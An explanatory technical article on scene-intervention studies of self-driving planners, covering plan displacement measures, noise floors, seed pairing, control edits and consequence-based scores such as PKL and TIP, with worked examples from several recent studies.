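# Measuring the effect of scene interventions on driving behavior

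## What is measured when a driving scene is edited

A self-driving car needs a component that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. In many research systems, this component is a neural network trained mainly to imitate recorded human or expert driving. Researchers call the network a driving model or planner, and the car it controls the ego vehicle.

When a planner trained by imitation brakes near a crossing, it may be responding to the pedestrian waiting there or to some feature of the street that happened to coincide with braking in the recordings. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing finished planners, gives the example of a planner that slows beside a particular building facade because the recorded drivers often slowed there. To separate the two possibilities, a researcher can remove the pedestrian from the scene, leave the rest alone, run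 the planner again and compare the two plans. The researcher can express the difference as a number of metres, a change in the gap to a pedestrian or a collision in a simulator, and these measures can lead to different conclusions.

### What a planner takes in and puts out

Planners differ widely in their inputs and outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists camera images, laser and radar scans, the vehicle's own speed and motion, maps, route commands and plain-language instructions among the inputs. Some planners output steering and throttle commands directly, but most recent ones output a trajectory, a series of future positions that a separate controller then follows.

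Autoware, an open-source driving system, plans 5 seconds ahead and gives a position, heading and speed for every tenth of a second. PlanT 2.0, a research planner, takes a list of surrounding objects instead of images of traffic. Each object has a class, position and heading, and the planner also receives a map image, the speed limit and the route. It returns eight positions a quarter of a second apart, which the system uses to calculate speed, and twenty path points one metre apart, which it uses to calculate steering. Vision-language-action models, a newer family that includes NVIDIA's Alpamayo, take in camera images and recent motion, generate a short text about the scene, and then produce a trajectory.

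### One change at a time

In a scene intervention, the researcher removes, inserts or alters one element of a scene and holds everything else fixed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) explain in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that when one input of a model is modified and the others are kept the same, any change in the output is the effect of that input.

Causal questions usually involve comparing two outcomes when only one can be observed. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so the doctor never learns how the same patient would have fared otherwise. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a paper on causal reasoning in language models, treats counterfactual outcomes as unobservable by definition. With a trained network, however, a researcher can run the same network on the original and altered inputs and read both outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*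 (2025) points this out for language models, and it is equally true of planners.

An edited run and the unedited run it is compared with should differ only in the edit. Many planners draw random numbers while they generate a trajectory, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared each edited run with an unedited run that started from the same random seed. The edit must also remove its target completely, so they discarded scenes in which, for instance, the red glare of a tail-light remained after the vehicle was removed.

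Holding everything else fixed also fixes the ego vehicle's speed, which can be a problem. If the recorded driver had already stopped for a pedestrian, the planner still receives a speed of zero after the pedestrian is removed, and it may plan to stay stopped for that reason alone. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, encountered this problem in a set of Singapore recordings where the ego vehicle mostly stood still. They reran the scenes with the input speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second so that more of the plans would reach the pedestrian.

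A benchmark score does not measure how editing a scene changes a planner's behavior. The simplest benchmarks compare the plan with the path that a human driver took in the recording. Yang and colleagues point out that a planner that habitually plans short trajectories never gets near a pedestrian, and can score as well as one that detects the pedestrian and yields. They tested six published planners on frames from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and found that removing the pedestrian changed each planner's average error against the human path by at most 0.07 m. That figure alone is weak evidence against the score, because the plans also changed little on these frames.

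Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed about 3,000 objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes images and ran Alpamayo 1 on each result. Among the 360 objects whose removal shifted the plan by about half a metre or more, the size of the shift had almost no correlation (0.03) with the change in error against the human path. Across all objects, 49.3% of removals brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human's, about what chance would give. The error measures how close the plan came to one recorded drive, so removing an object can move the plan a long way with little change in the error.

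### Four choices in every study

Every study of this kind requires choosing what to edit, which outcome to record, what to compare it with and how to pool the results. Two studies with the same description can differ on all four choices.

Edits act at different points in the system. Panda and colleagues replace the object in the camera image with plausible background. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez delete an entry from PlanT's object list, and Guo and colleagues replace the network's internal vector for one detected object with a neutral value. Editing the image tests the whole system, including whether the network detected the object. Deleting a list entry takes detection for granted and tests only the planning. Studies also differ in which objects they remove. Panda and colleagues removed every object their detector found, Yang and colleagues removed a pedestrian close to the vehicle's path, and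 Manalu and colleagues removed the object that the model's own text had named as important. An average over objects the model named as important is weak evidence about its response to the other objects in a scene.

The outcomes researchers can measure depend on whether the plan is carried out. In open-loop testing, they run the planner on recorded frames, and its plan doesn't affect the recording. They can measure how far the edit moved the plan, how it changed the planned speed, or how close the planned path would have come to another road user. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the plan, so each action changes the planner's next input. Researchers can then measure collisions or the share of the route completed. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop testing takes few resources and is easy to repeat but cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop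 testing can show this, but it takes more resources and uses a simulated world that differs from the real one.

Most studies compare the edited scene with the original. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, instead start from an empty road and add one object at a time. They justify this with a T-junction where the ego vehicle must wait for two approaching cars before turning left. If either car is removed, the ego vehicle still has to wait for the other, so both cars appear irrelevant when tested by removal. Either car stops the ego vehicle when added alone to the empty junction.

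A study may also need a reference for judging the size of an effect. Manalu and colleagues express plan changes as a share of the change caused by blanking all the cameras. Reversing the decision stated in Alpamayo-1.5's own text moved its plan 0.64 m further than a harmless paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 m, so the effect of the reversal was 19% of the reference. Most effects will look small by this measure because blanking the cameras is a drastic edit. Yang and colleagues chose a milder reference, a night-style darkening of the image that should leave the correct plan unchanged.

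The way results are pooled can change how object classes rank. In the data of Panda and colleagues, buses moved the plan most on average (0.66 m, against 0.35 m for cars). But cars, which far outnumber buses in the data set (1,566 to 47), were the most influential object in the most scenes (78 of 210, against nine for buses).

### Plan displacement

The commonest open-loop outcome is plan displacement, the distance between the plan made on the original scene and the plan made on the edited one. Let $p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the planned positions on the original scene at successive moments, and $p'_1, \dots, p'_T$ those on the edited scene. Two summaries are standard, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

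$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - p'_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - p'_T \rVert$$

ADE averages the gap over the whole horizon, and FDE is the gap at the end. If two plans drift apart steadily and finish 6 m apart, the FDE is 6 m and the ADE is about 3 m.

The names ADE and FDE come from trajectory forecasting, where the second trajectory is the one the human driver actually took, so the distance is an error. Manalu and colleagues state that they instead apply the formulas to two plans from the same model. Every ADE or FDE between an original and an edited scene has this meaning, and neither plan counts as the right answer. The two uses can give opposite impressions of the same edit. If the plan for the original scene ends 3 m short of where the human driver ended and the plan for the edited scene ends 3 m beyond, the final error against the human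 is 3 m for both, and the edit seems to have had no effect. The displacement between the two plans, however, is 6 m.

A displacement in metres also depends on the horizon and on how the plan's points are spaced. Yang and colleagues use a horizon of 2.5 seconds, the longest their six planners share, while Autoware's plans run to 5 seconds, which gives a braking plan twice as long to fall behind. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compute ADE over PlanT's path points, which lie at fixed distances along the path and have no timing. A plan that follows the same line at half the speed therefore has an ADE of zero, so they record the change in planned speed separately.

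### Reliance, and reliance that matters for safety

Guo and colleagues define a plan's reliance on an object as how much the plan changes when they remove the object. Reliance in this sense does not imply that the planner is right or wrong. It is safety-relevant when the plan made without the object would be less safe in the original scene, which researchers can check by laying that "blind" plan over the scene. A plan change is incidental if it neither adds nor removes risk, or if it comes from noise or from the edit itself.

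Manalu and colleagues warn that a larger displacement means only that the plan moved more, and the new trajectory may be better, worse or no different in safety. A large displacement can come from a car setting off a little sooner on an open road, while a shift of thirty centimetres to one side can decide whether the car clips a cyclist. Zero displacement is also ambiguous, because the object may be harmless or the network may have failed to register a dangerous one.

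Researchers disagree about which of the two notions to call "relevance". Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define it as influence on the vehicle's driving, and cite earlier work that counts an object as relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision. Two junction scenes from Lusvarghi and colleagues, both with the ego vehicle approaching at 50 km/h, show the difference. In one, a car from the left turns across its path, Autoware plans to slow down, and the ADE against an empty road is 6.1 m. In the other, the car stops and gives way, the plan is identical to the one for an empty road, and the ADE is zero. Human annotators in an earlier data set had marked a car that gave way like this as important, and Lusvarghi and colleagues fault them for it. But a human driver has to allow for the waiting car pulling out, while their planner did not, because the simulator gave it each car's true future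 path.

### An example scene

A small invented example, including the planner and its responses, makes the measures easier to compare. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s along a straight road, and its planner looks 5 seconds ahead. A stopped car, A, has its rear bumper 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle. A second stopped car, B, is beyond A, with its rear bumper 26 m ahead of the ego vehicle. A billboard, C, stands at the roadside. The table gives the distance the planner plans to cover in the 5 seconds for each set of objects that might be present.

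| Objects present | Planned distance |
|---|---|
| None | 50 m |
| A | 15 m |
| B | 21 m |
| C | 46 m |
| A and B | 15 m |
| A and C | 15 m |
| B and C | 21 m |
| A, B and C | 15 m |

The planner keeps its speed on an empty road and stops 5 m short of the nearest car when there is one. If there is no car, it slows slightly for the billboard, even though nothing in the traffic requires it to.

The usual experiment starts with all three objects in place and removes one at a time. Because the road is straight, the change in planned distance equals the FDE. Removing A lengthens the plan from 15 m to 21 m, an FDE of 6 m. Removing only B or only C leaves the plan at 15 m, an FDE of 0 m. Car B therefore gets the same score as the billboard, although this planner would stop for B on any road where A was missing. The experiment also misses the planner's response to the billboard, which appears only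 when both cars are gone.

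## Plan displacement, and how to tell it from noise

The planner in the invented example returns the same distance whenever it receives the same objects, but Alpamayo builds each trajectory from random numbers, so two runs on the same unedited image give different plans. The edit itself also disturbs the plan, because the software that paints over a pedestrian has to generate the road behind them. When a plan moves half a metre after a removal, the researcher has to work out how much of the change is due to the pedestrian.

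### Removing every object from 210 street scenes

Panda and colleagues call their removal method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. From each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they took the front-camera frame in which a detection program found the most objects. These frames had between 6 and 32 detected objects each. A second program outlined each object, and a Google image generator painted background over it.

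Alpamayo 1 produces several possible trajectories for one image. The researchers averaged the $K$ sampled trajectories point by point, once for the original frame and once for the edited frame, and calculated the ADE between the two average trajectories. The average position at step $t$ is

$$\bar p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}$$

Forecasting benchmarks usually keep only the best of the $K$ samples, the one closest to the reference, but doing so here would hide real effects. Suppose all the plans for the original frame stop after 15 m. With the pedestrian removed, five of six plans continue for 30 m and one stops after 15 m. The best-of-six distance is zero, while the average endpoints are 12.5 m apart. Panda and colleagues reject the best-of-$K$ measure because a single matching sample would count as evidence that the object had no influence.

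The average can also hide an effect. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs straight through it. If every plan runs straight once the obstacle is removed, the displacement between the two averages is close to zero.

The table gives the ADE in metres after removal for the larger classes and two small ones.

| Class | Objects | First quartile | Mean | Third quartile | Largest |
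|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 3.93 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 3.55 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 4.53 |
| Person | 604 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 5.28 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 7.78 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1.90 |

Removing a car moved the plan by about 5 cm or less in a quarter of cases. The mean for cars is close to the third quartile, so a minority of large shifts accounts for most of the average. Removing a fire hydrant moved the plan further on average than removing a person, even though a hydrant rarely gives a driver a reason to change course. Seventeen hydrants are too few for a precise mean, but either Alpamayo 1 responds to hydrants or removing any roadside object shifts the plan by roughly half a metre.

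The clearest evidence for the method comes from traffic lights. Panda and colleagues could determine the colour of 119 of the 531 lights from the pixels. Removing a red light moved the plan 0.758 m on average, against 0.229 m for a green one, and moved the end of the plan 2.24 m, against 0.67 m. A model that stops for red lights should behave this way, because removing the light removes the reason to wait. Removing a green light should hardly change the plan even if the model uses the light, because the car may also proceed through a junction with no visible light. Turning the green light red would be a better test of whether the model uses it. The figure for red lights may be too low, since many junctions have several lights and the others stayed in the image.

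Displacement also rose with the size of the object in the image, with a correlation of about 0.25. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the next one 13,932, and objects below fifth place fewer than 5,000. The researchers conclude that physically larger objects have more causal influence, but two other explanations would produce the same pattern. Nearby objects look large and usually matter more to the driver. Larger objects also leave larger holes for the image generator to fill, so the edit itself could cause more displacement. The study has no comparison that could separate these explanations.

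### How stable the rankings are

Panda and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds (the starting values for a computer's random number generator) and ranked the objects in each scene by ADE. Only 5.7% of objects kept their rank. Of the objects that reached the top three, 39.7% stayed there. An object's best and worst ranks over the three runs were 4.7 places apart on average. Scenes had about 14 objects on average, so purely random ranks would give a gap of about 7 places. The rankings therefore carry some information about the objects, but a single run is weak evidence of which object mattered most.

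Some of the rankings look strange. In one scene a tennis racket was the most influential object, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the vehicle's path. The researchers infer that the model rarely relies on a single object and combines several, such as a person on a crossing and two red lights. That may be right, but the random draws could also produce such rankings. The displacements for many objects in a scene differ by only a few centimetres, so a small random shift in the plans is enough to reorder them.

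The researchers also report that the top object in a scene lay, on average, 2.4 standard deviations above the scene's mean, and they take this as a sign that one object usually dominates. But the largest of 14 skewed values will often lie that far out by chance, and this bias affects any average over top-ranked objects.

Running the original image twice with different seeds and measuring the distance between the two plans would help distinguish an intervention's effect from noise. Panda and colleagues don't report this baseline, though they could have calculated it because they ran the original frames under three seeds. They describe their measures as "seed-stable", but the evidence they give on seeds is the table in which ranks change from one seed to another.

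The same doubt applies to their analysis of the network's internal signals. In Alpamayo 1, a language model passes a signal to a separate component that generates the trajectory. In about 17% of removals, that signal barely changed, yet the trajectory moved by more than the median amount, by up to 1.18 m. The researchers suggest that the object influenced the trajectory by another route, but different random draws in the trajectory component would produce the same pattern.

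The set-up also limits how far the results apply to Alpamayo 1 in normal use. The researchers blanked every camera except the front one to isolate its view, and gave the model a single still image. The comparison between original and edited frames is fair because both went through the same procedure. But without side views or any visual evidence of how other road users are moving, the model may depend on individual objects more or less than usual.

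The preprint needs correction in several places. It gives the displacement for buses as the placeholder "X, Y m". The data set contains 3,062 removals, but the analysis of accuracy covers 2,975 objects. The near-zero correlation with accuracy is computed on 360 objects that the text calls the top quarter, although a quarter of 2,975 is about 740. The broad patterns probably hold despite these errors, but readers should wait for a corrected version before using the exact values.

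### Random draws

A short calculation shows how much displacement random draws can produce. Suppose that the end points of the sampled plans for one image scatter along the road with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a researcher averages $K$ plans for the original image and $K$ for the edited one. If the edit has no effect and all the draws are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

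$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ m and $K = 6$, this is 1.15 m, and the average FDE will be about 0.9 m. For comparison, the mean FDE for cars in Panda and colleagues' data is 0.98 m. The 2 m is invented, but it isn't extreme for a plan several seconds long.

Averaging over more scenes doesn't remove this bias, because displacement is a distance and random shifts forward and backward both count as positive instead of canceling. A thousand scenes would give a very precise estimate of 0.9 m for an object with no effect. Only a larger $K$ reduces this value, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

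Seed pairing, which starts the original and edited runs from the same random numbers, takes less compute. Manalu and colleagues used three seeds in every scene and kept the camera order, timestamps, image processing and vehicle-motion inputs identical within each pair.

Pairing plans by seed has two weaknesses. First, the same seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers at each step. Alpamayo-1.5 writes a sentence about the scene before it generates a trajectory. If both steps draw from one stream of random numbers, an edit that makes the sentence a word longer changes the numbers used for the trajectory. Second, a paired comparison on an unedited image gives a displacement of exactly zero by construction. That zero can't serve as the noise floor for an edited image, where changing a few irrelevant pixels may switch a sampled plan from waiting to going.

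A study needs both paired seeds and a measurement of ordinary run-to-run variation. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, a study of Alpamayo-1.5, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in a driving simulator. They inserted a stopped car into reconstructed scenes, and the collision rate rose sharply. The rate showed no comparable shift when they drove the unedited scenes a second time, so sampling noise can't explain the rise. An open-loop study could make the same comparison with very little extra computation.

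### Harmless edits as a control

A harmless edit shows how far the plan moves when a researcher changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter. Manalu and colleagues use a paraphrase for this purpose. Most of their experiments edit the text that a vision-language-action model writes before it plans, and any change of wording could shift the plan even if the meaning stays the same. For each scene $s$ they therefore subtract the displacement caused by a paraphrase from the displacement caused by the edit $T$:

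$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

They also fed each model its own unedited text through the same channel to check that the procedure worked.

Subtracting the displacement caused by a paraphrase can change the conclusion. For ORION, one of the four models, replacing the decision with a wrong one moved the plan 0.018 m less than a paraphrase did. The raw displacement alone would have looked like evidence that ORION takes the decision in its text into account.

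Subtracting the noise distance from the measured distance also understates small effects. If the edit's true effect shifts the plan by $e$ and the wording shifts it by $n$ in an unrelated direction, the combined shift is roughly $\sqrt{e^2+n^2}$, and the subtraction leaves $\sqrt{e^2+n^2}-n$. With 1 m of noise, a true effect of 1 m comes out as 0.41 m, and a true effect of 3 m comes out as 2.16 m. A result near zero therefore means the effect is small compared with the noise, but it may still be real.

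For an image, the nearest equivalent to a paraphrase is to paint over a patch of empty road. The researcher moves the outline of the removed object to an empty part of the road, fills it with the same image generator and runs the planner again. The plan should hardly move. If it moves as much as it did when the pedestrian was removed, the earlier shift is no evidence that the planner relies on the pedestrian. The patch should match the object's size and approximate position in the image, because a large repaired area in the middle of the road may disturb the network more than a small one at the edge.

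Panda and colleagues report no such control, but they have two editing programs, one from Google and one built from open-source tools. Removing the same objects with both and comparing the plans would show how far the choice of background moves the plan.

Manalu and colleagues checked the quality of their edits with people instead. Five annotators each rated 100 edited clips from three removal programs on a five-point scale for realism, completeness of the removal, leftover shadows and reflections, and damage to the rest of the image. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two, and the researchers used it for the experiment. The ratings show that the edits look right to people, but a network can react to differences that people don't notice, so the ratings don't replace a measurement on the planner.

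Their main text gives no displacement values for object removal, although the method section defines a displacement measure. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that the models' explanations no longer mentioned the removed object, but the plans didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would move right to avoid a truck. After the removal, the explanation was that it would move left to avoid another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Inspection can find such cases, but it can't measure how common they are or how far the plans moved.

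A simulator can render a scene without an object, so no background has to be painted in where the object was. Cercola and colleagues rendered each test site in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, once with a stationary obstacle and once without it, and kept the vehicle's motion and everything else the same. The drawback is that the whole scene is synthetic.

The number of removed objects matters too. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to test models that predict where a recorded vehicle will go next. Five people labelled every road user that might influence the recorded vehicle. A road user counted as causal if any of the five chose it, and on average 13% did. The researchers deleted groups of road users from the input and measured how much the error against the recorded path changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell.

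| Agents removed | Mean absolute change in error | Scenes where error fell |
|---|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| Non-causal agents, as many as there are causal ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary agents | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

The changes in error are averages over all the models, and the shares of scenes come from one model, MultiPath++. Removing all the irrelevant (non-causal) agents changed the error almost as much as removing all the relevant (causal) ones, but non-causal agents are far more numerous. When Roelofs and colleagues removed equal numbers of each, deleting causal agents had nearly three times the effect. Without this matched comparison, the models would have looked unable to tell relevant agents from irrelevant ones. They seem sensitive to the relevance of the deleted agents, but also to the number deleted,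 which may be because nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data.

The sign of each change in error matters because improvements and deteriorations can cancel out in the average. Removing all non-causal agents raised MultiPath++'s average error by only 0.019 m, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but the average absolute change was 0.141 m, about seven times as large. The error fell in about as many scenes as it rose, and Panda and colleagues found the same even split for Alpamayo 1 four years later.

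Since error against one recorded path is a poor guide to how far a prediction moved, Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predictions directly. They drew the six predicted paths for each version of the scene on a grid of half-metre squares, then divided the number of squares that both sets covered by the number that either set covered. A value of 1 means the two sets cover the same squares, and 0 means they share none. This measure would detect the change when half the plans pass an obstacle on each side, which an average trajectory misses. It ignores timing, so a plan that covers the same ground more slowly counts as unchanged.

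### A noise floor for PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as input and attaches a position number to each entry, so the order of the objects slightly affects the plan even though it carries no information about the road. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this effect by reordering the objects in many scenes and recording how far the planned speed and path moved. They took the 99th percentile of each distribution as the noise floor, which was 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path's ADE.

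For each object $o$ they then removed its entry, measured the change in planned speed $\Delta v_o$ and in the path, and calculated the relevance ratio

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

An object is relevant if $R_o$ exceeds 1, meaning its removal changed the speed or the path more than 99% of reorderings did.

On a road with one lane in each direction, the planned speed might be 5 m/s behind a slow car and 9 m/s with the car removed, while the planned path shifts by 0.3 m on average. The speed ratio is 4.0/2.0 = 2.0 and the path ratio is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, so $R_o$ is 2.0 and the car is relevant. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the planner might overtake the same car and barely change its speed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use the maximum of the two ratios so that the car counts as relevant on either road.

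The overtaking case also shows how high the floor is. If the planner drifts steadily into the next lane, 3.5 m to the side, over the 20 m of its planned path, the ADE is about 1.8 m and the ratio is 1.2. If the lane change takes twice the distance, the path ends only 1.75 m to the side, the ADE is about 0.9 m and the ratio is 0.6. The car would then count as irrelevant even though the planner is changing lanes to pass it.

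The speed floor has the same drawback. A planner that slows by 1.8 m/s for a pedestrian at the kerb gives a ratio of 0.9, so the method can't distinguish this response from the effect of reordering the list. An object whose effect falls below the floor may still influence the plan. A planner that responded less to the order of its inputs would have a lower floor, so the same experiment could find weaker dependencies.

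A few irrelevant objects will still pass the test. If removing an irrelevant object disturbs the plan as much as a random reordering does, each ratio exceeds 1 about 1% of the time, so up to 2% of such objects appear relevant. In a scene with ten irrelevant objects, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 20%. The test also uses the same floor for all road types, so if the plan varies more at intersections than on straight roads, false positives will concentrate at intersections.

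The choice of floor affects later results, because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the ratio to judge a different method. Many researchers treat a network's attention weights, which set how strongly each input affects the output, as a sign of importance. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared those weights with $R_o$ in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. On straight single-lane roads, with a strict threshold on the weights, the object singled out by attention was relevant in only 27.9% of cases. Some of the objects classed as irrelevant may have changed the plan by less than the floor, but the result is still evidence against using attention to find large effects, which are what the ratio detects.

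The Autoware study uses no floor, so Lusvarghi and colleagues count an object as relevant if it produces any ADE above zero. This is reasonable only for a planner that produces the same plan every time from the same input, and Autoware's identical plans in their yielding-car scene suggest that it can. The rule also treats a 1 cm change the same as a 10 m one, so they use the ADE as a graded score. They trained a small model to predict that score in about a millisecond per object from the positions and motions of the object and the vehicle. Its typical error was 0.5 m, so it can't reliably distinguish an object with no effect from one that moves the plan by 20 or 30 cm.

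### Scaling by a large change

A noise floor is the smallest displacement worth interpreting. Manalu and colleagues also use a camera-blanking reference to judge whether a displacement is large and to compare planners whose plans vary by different amounts. The table gives some of their results on NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings. Both text effects are net of the paraphrase control.

| Model | Cameras blanked (ADE) | Text deleted | Decision rewritten wrongly |
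|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 2.58 m | 0.667 m (26%) | 0.261 m (10%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 3.24 m | 0.219 m (7%) | 0.483 m (15%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 3.28 m | 0.005 m (0.2%) | 0.639 m (19%) |

AutoVLA's plans moved most when its text was removed and less when the text gave the wrong decision, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. The percentages allow comparison across models, but they depend on the size of the camera effect, which is the denominator.

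Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from Alpamayo-1.5 on 120 recorded clips and measured how far the average of six sampled trajectories moved, separately along the road and to the side. Removing the vehicle's recent motion shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 on 120 clips that NVIDIA had flagged as unusual, with roadworks or dense pedestrian traffic. The gap mostly disappeared for sideways shifts. An effect that is large relative to that of blanking the cameras could therefore be negligible relative to that of removing recent motion, at least for braking and accelerating.

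For some planners, the denominator may be close to zero. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) studies planners that receive the vehicle's speed, the following distance and the speed of the car ahead as text. Replacing every camera frame with plain grey left their trajectory error essentially unchanged. The plans could have changed without changing the error, but if they hardly moved, dividing by the camera effect would make every other effect look very large.

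A planner that ignores its cameras would also have a displacement near zero whenever a researcher erased an object from the image. The camera effect is therefore worth reporting in metres alongside the percentages, because it shows whether the planner used the images enough for an object removal to be informative.

### What displacement can show

If a study pairs its seeds, and removing an object moves the plan well beyond the noise floor while editing a matched patch of empty road does not, the researcher can conclude that the planner's output depends on that object in that scene, with the other objects present. This is a causal finding about the network, which reading its attention weights can't provide.

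A change in the plan doesn't establish that the object deserved a response. Guo and colleagues found frames in which an object that couldn't physically affect the vehicle shifted the SparseDrive planner's plan as far as a real hazard did. Comparing the plan with the recorded driver's path doesn't establish it either. In one scene from Panda and colleagues, removing one car brought Alpamayo 1's best trajectory 2.49 m closer to the human's, and removing another instead brought it 1.90 m closer. They suggest that the model was relying too heavily on those cars, but it may just as well have been more cautious than that particular driver, and the recording can't show which.

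A large displacement also does not establish that the response was sufficient. When Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle 8 m ahead of the vehicle, most of Alpamayo-1.5's plans braked almost to a stop. That was a large change in the right direction compared with the same site without the obstacle, but the plans still ran into the obstacle.

Small displacements are just as hard to interpret. In another test, the same researchers took a stopped car 8 m ahead, facing along the lane, and turned it sideways. The share of the model's written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. They take this as supporting evidence that the plan responds weakly to the model's reasoning, and note that turning the car also changed the image. But the car blocked the lane in both positions, so a good plan would also have changed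 little. To tell whether the plan needed to change, a researcher has to check the blind plan against the full scene.

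## Scoring a plan change by its consequences

Researchers working on object detectors ran into the same problem some years earlier. For a planner that takes a list of objects, a detector missing a car has the same effect as deleting the car from the list, and reporting a car that isn't there has the same effect as adding one. Standard detection scores count every miss alike, whether the car is parked far away or braking just ahead. To weight errors by their effect on driving, several groups ran a planner once on the true objects and once on the detector's output and compared the plans. They disagreed about whether the size of the change in the plan is a good measure of the harm.

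### Planner KL divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. The network takes a map and the positions of surrounding objects over the past two seconds, and predicts where the vehicle will be at quarter-second intervals up to about four seconds ahead. Each prediction divides the road into squares 0.3 m wide and gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each one.

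Let $P_t$ be the map for moment $t$ when the network receives the true objects, and $Q_t$ the map when it receives the detector's output. The planner KL divergence (PKL) adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, over all moments:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x P_t(x)\,\log\frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}$$

PKL is zero for a perfect detector. It is large when the planner gives a position high probability based on the true objects but low probability based on the detected ones. Because the formula compares whole distributions, it also accounts for plans that could pass an obstacle on either side, a split that is lost in an average trajectory.

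Philion and colleagues tested PKL by removing each object from a scene in turn and recalculating it. The objects with the highest values were not always the nearest. When they removed five vehicles at a time, PKL was higher if the missing vehicles were faster or closer to the ego vehicle. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard score that combines the share of objects found with errors in their position, size and speed, stayed roughly the same.

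They also showed crowd workers pairs of detection errors from the same scene, chosen so that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked their danger in opposite orders. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses on 75 scenes. The researchers caution that some comments suggest the workers had misunderstood the task. The nuScenes score was also a weak baseline, since it takes little account of where an object is.

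The PKL formula doesn't include the future positions of other road users. Philion and colleagues start from the joint future of everyone in the scene and assume that nobody receives new observations within the horizon. The other road users then can't react to the ego vehicle's error, so their terms cancel and only the ego vehicle's distribution remains. PKL can therefore show that a plan has changed, but not that the new plan leads to a collision.

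PKL is close to a measure of plan displacement. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows that for a deterministic planner, a smoothed version of PKL is at most a sum of squared distances between the plans plus a constant. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the same displacement counts for more when the planner is more certain.

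In the invented example scene, removing car A moves the end of the plan by 6 m, and removing the billboard from an otherwise empty road moves it by 4 m. Suppose the planner's end points have a standard deviation of 2 m behind a car and 1 m on the open road. The divergence at the final moment is then 4.5 for the car and 8 for the billboard, so the billboard appears to matter more.

### The detour and the collision

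Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that the size of the change in a vehicle's behavior is a poor measure of how harmful an error is. In one of their cases, the detector reports a traffic cone that doesn't exist, and the vehicle makes a long detour around it. In another, an error about a real cone causes only a slight swerve, but the vehicle hits the cone, which is a much worse outcome. In a third, there are two equally good ways past an obstacle, so switching from one to the other changes the plan a lot but does no harm.

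They propose a score, TIP, based on the planner's own reasons for choosing a plan. It applies to planners that assign each candidate action a utility, a number that combines safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and pick the action with the highest expected value. Let $a^*$ be the best action given the true scene. Let $EU_p(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given the true scene, and $EU_q(a)$ its expected utility given the detector's output. The score is the largest loss of preference for $a^*$ over any alternative:

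$$\mathrm{TIP} = \min_a \Big( \big[EU_q(a^*) - EU_q(a)\big] - \big[EU_p(a^*) - EU_p(a)\big] \Big)$$

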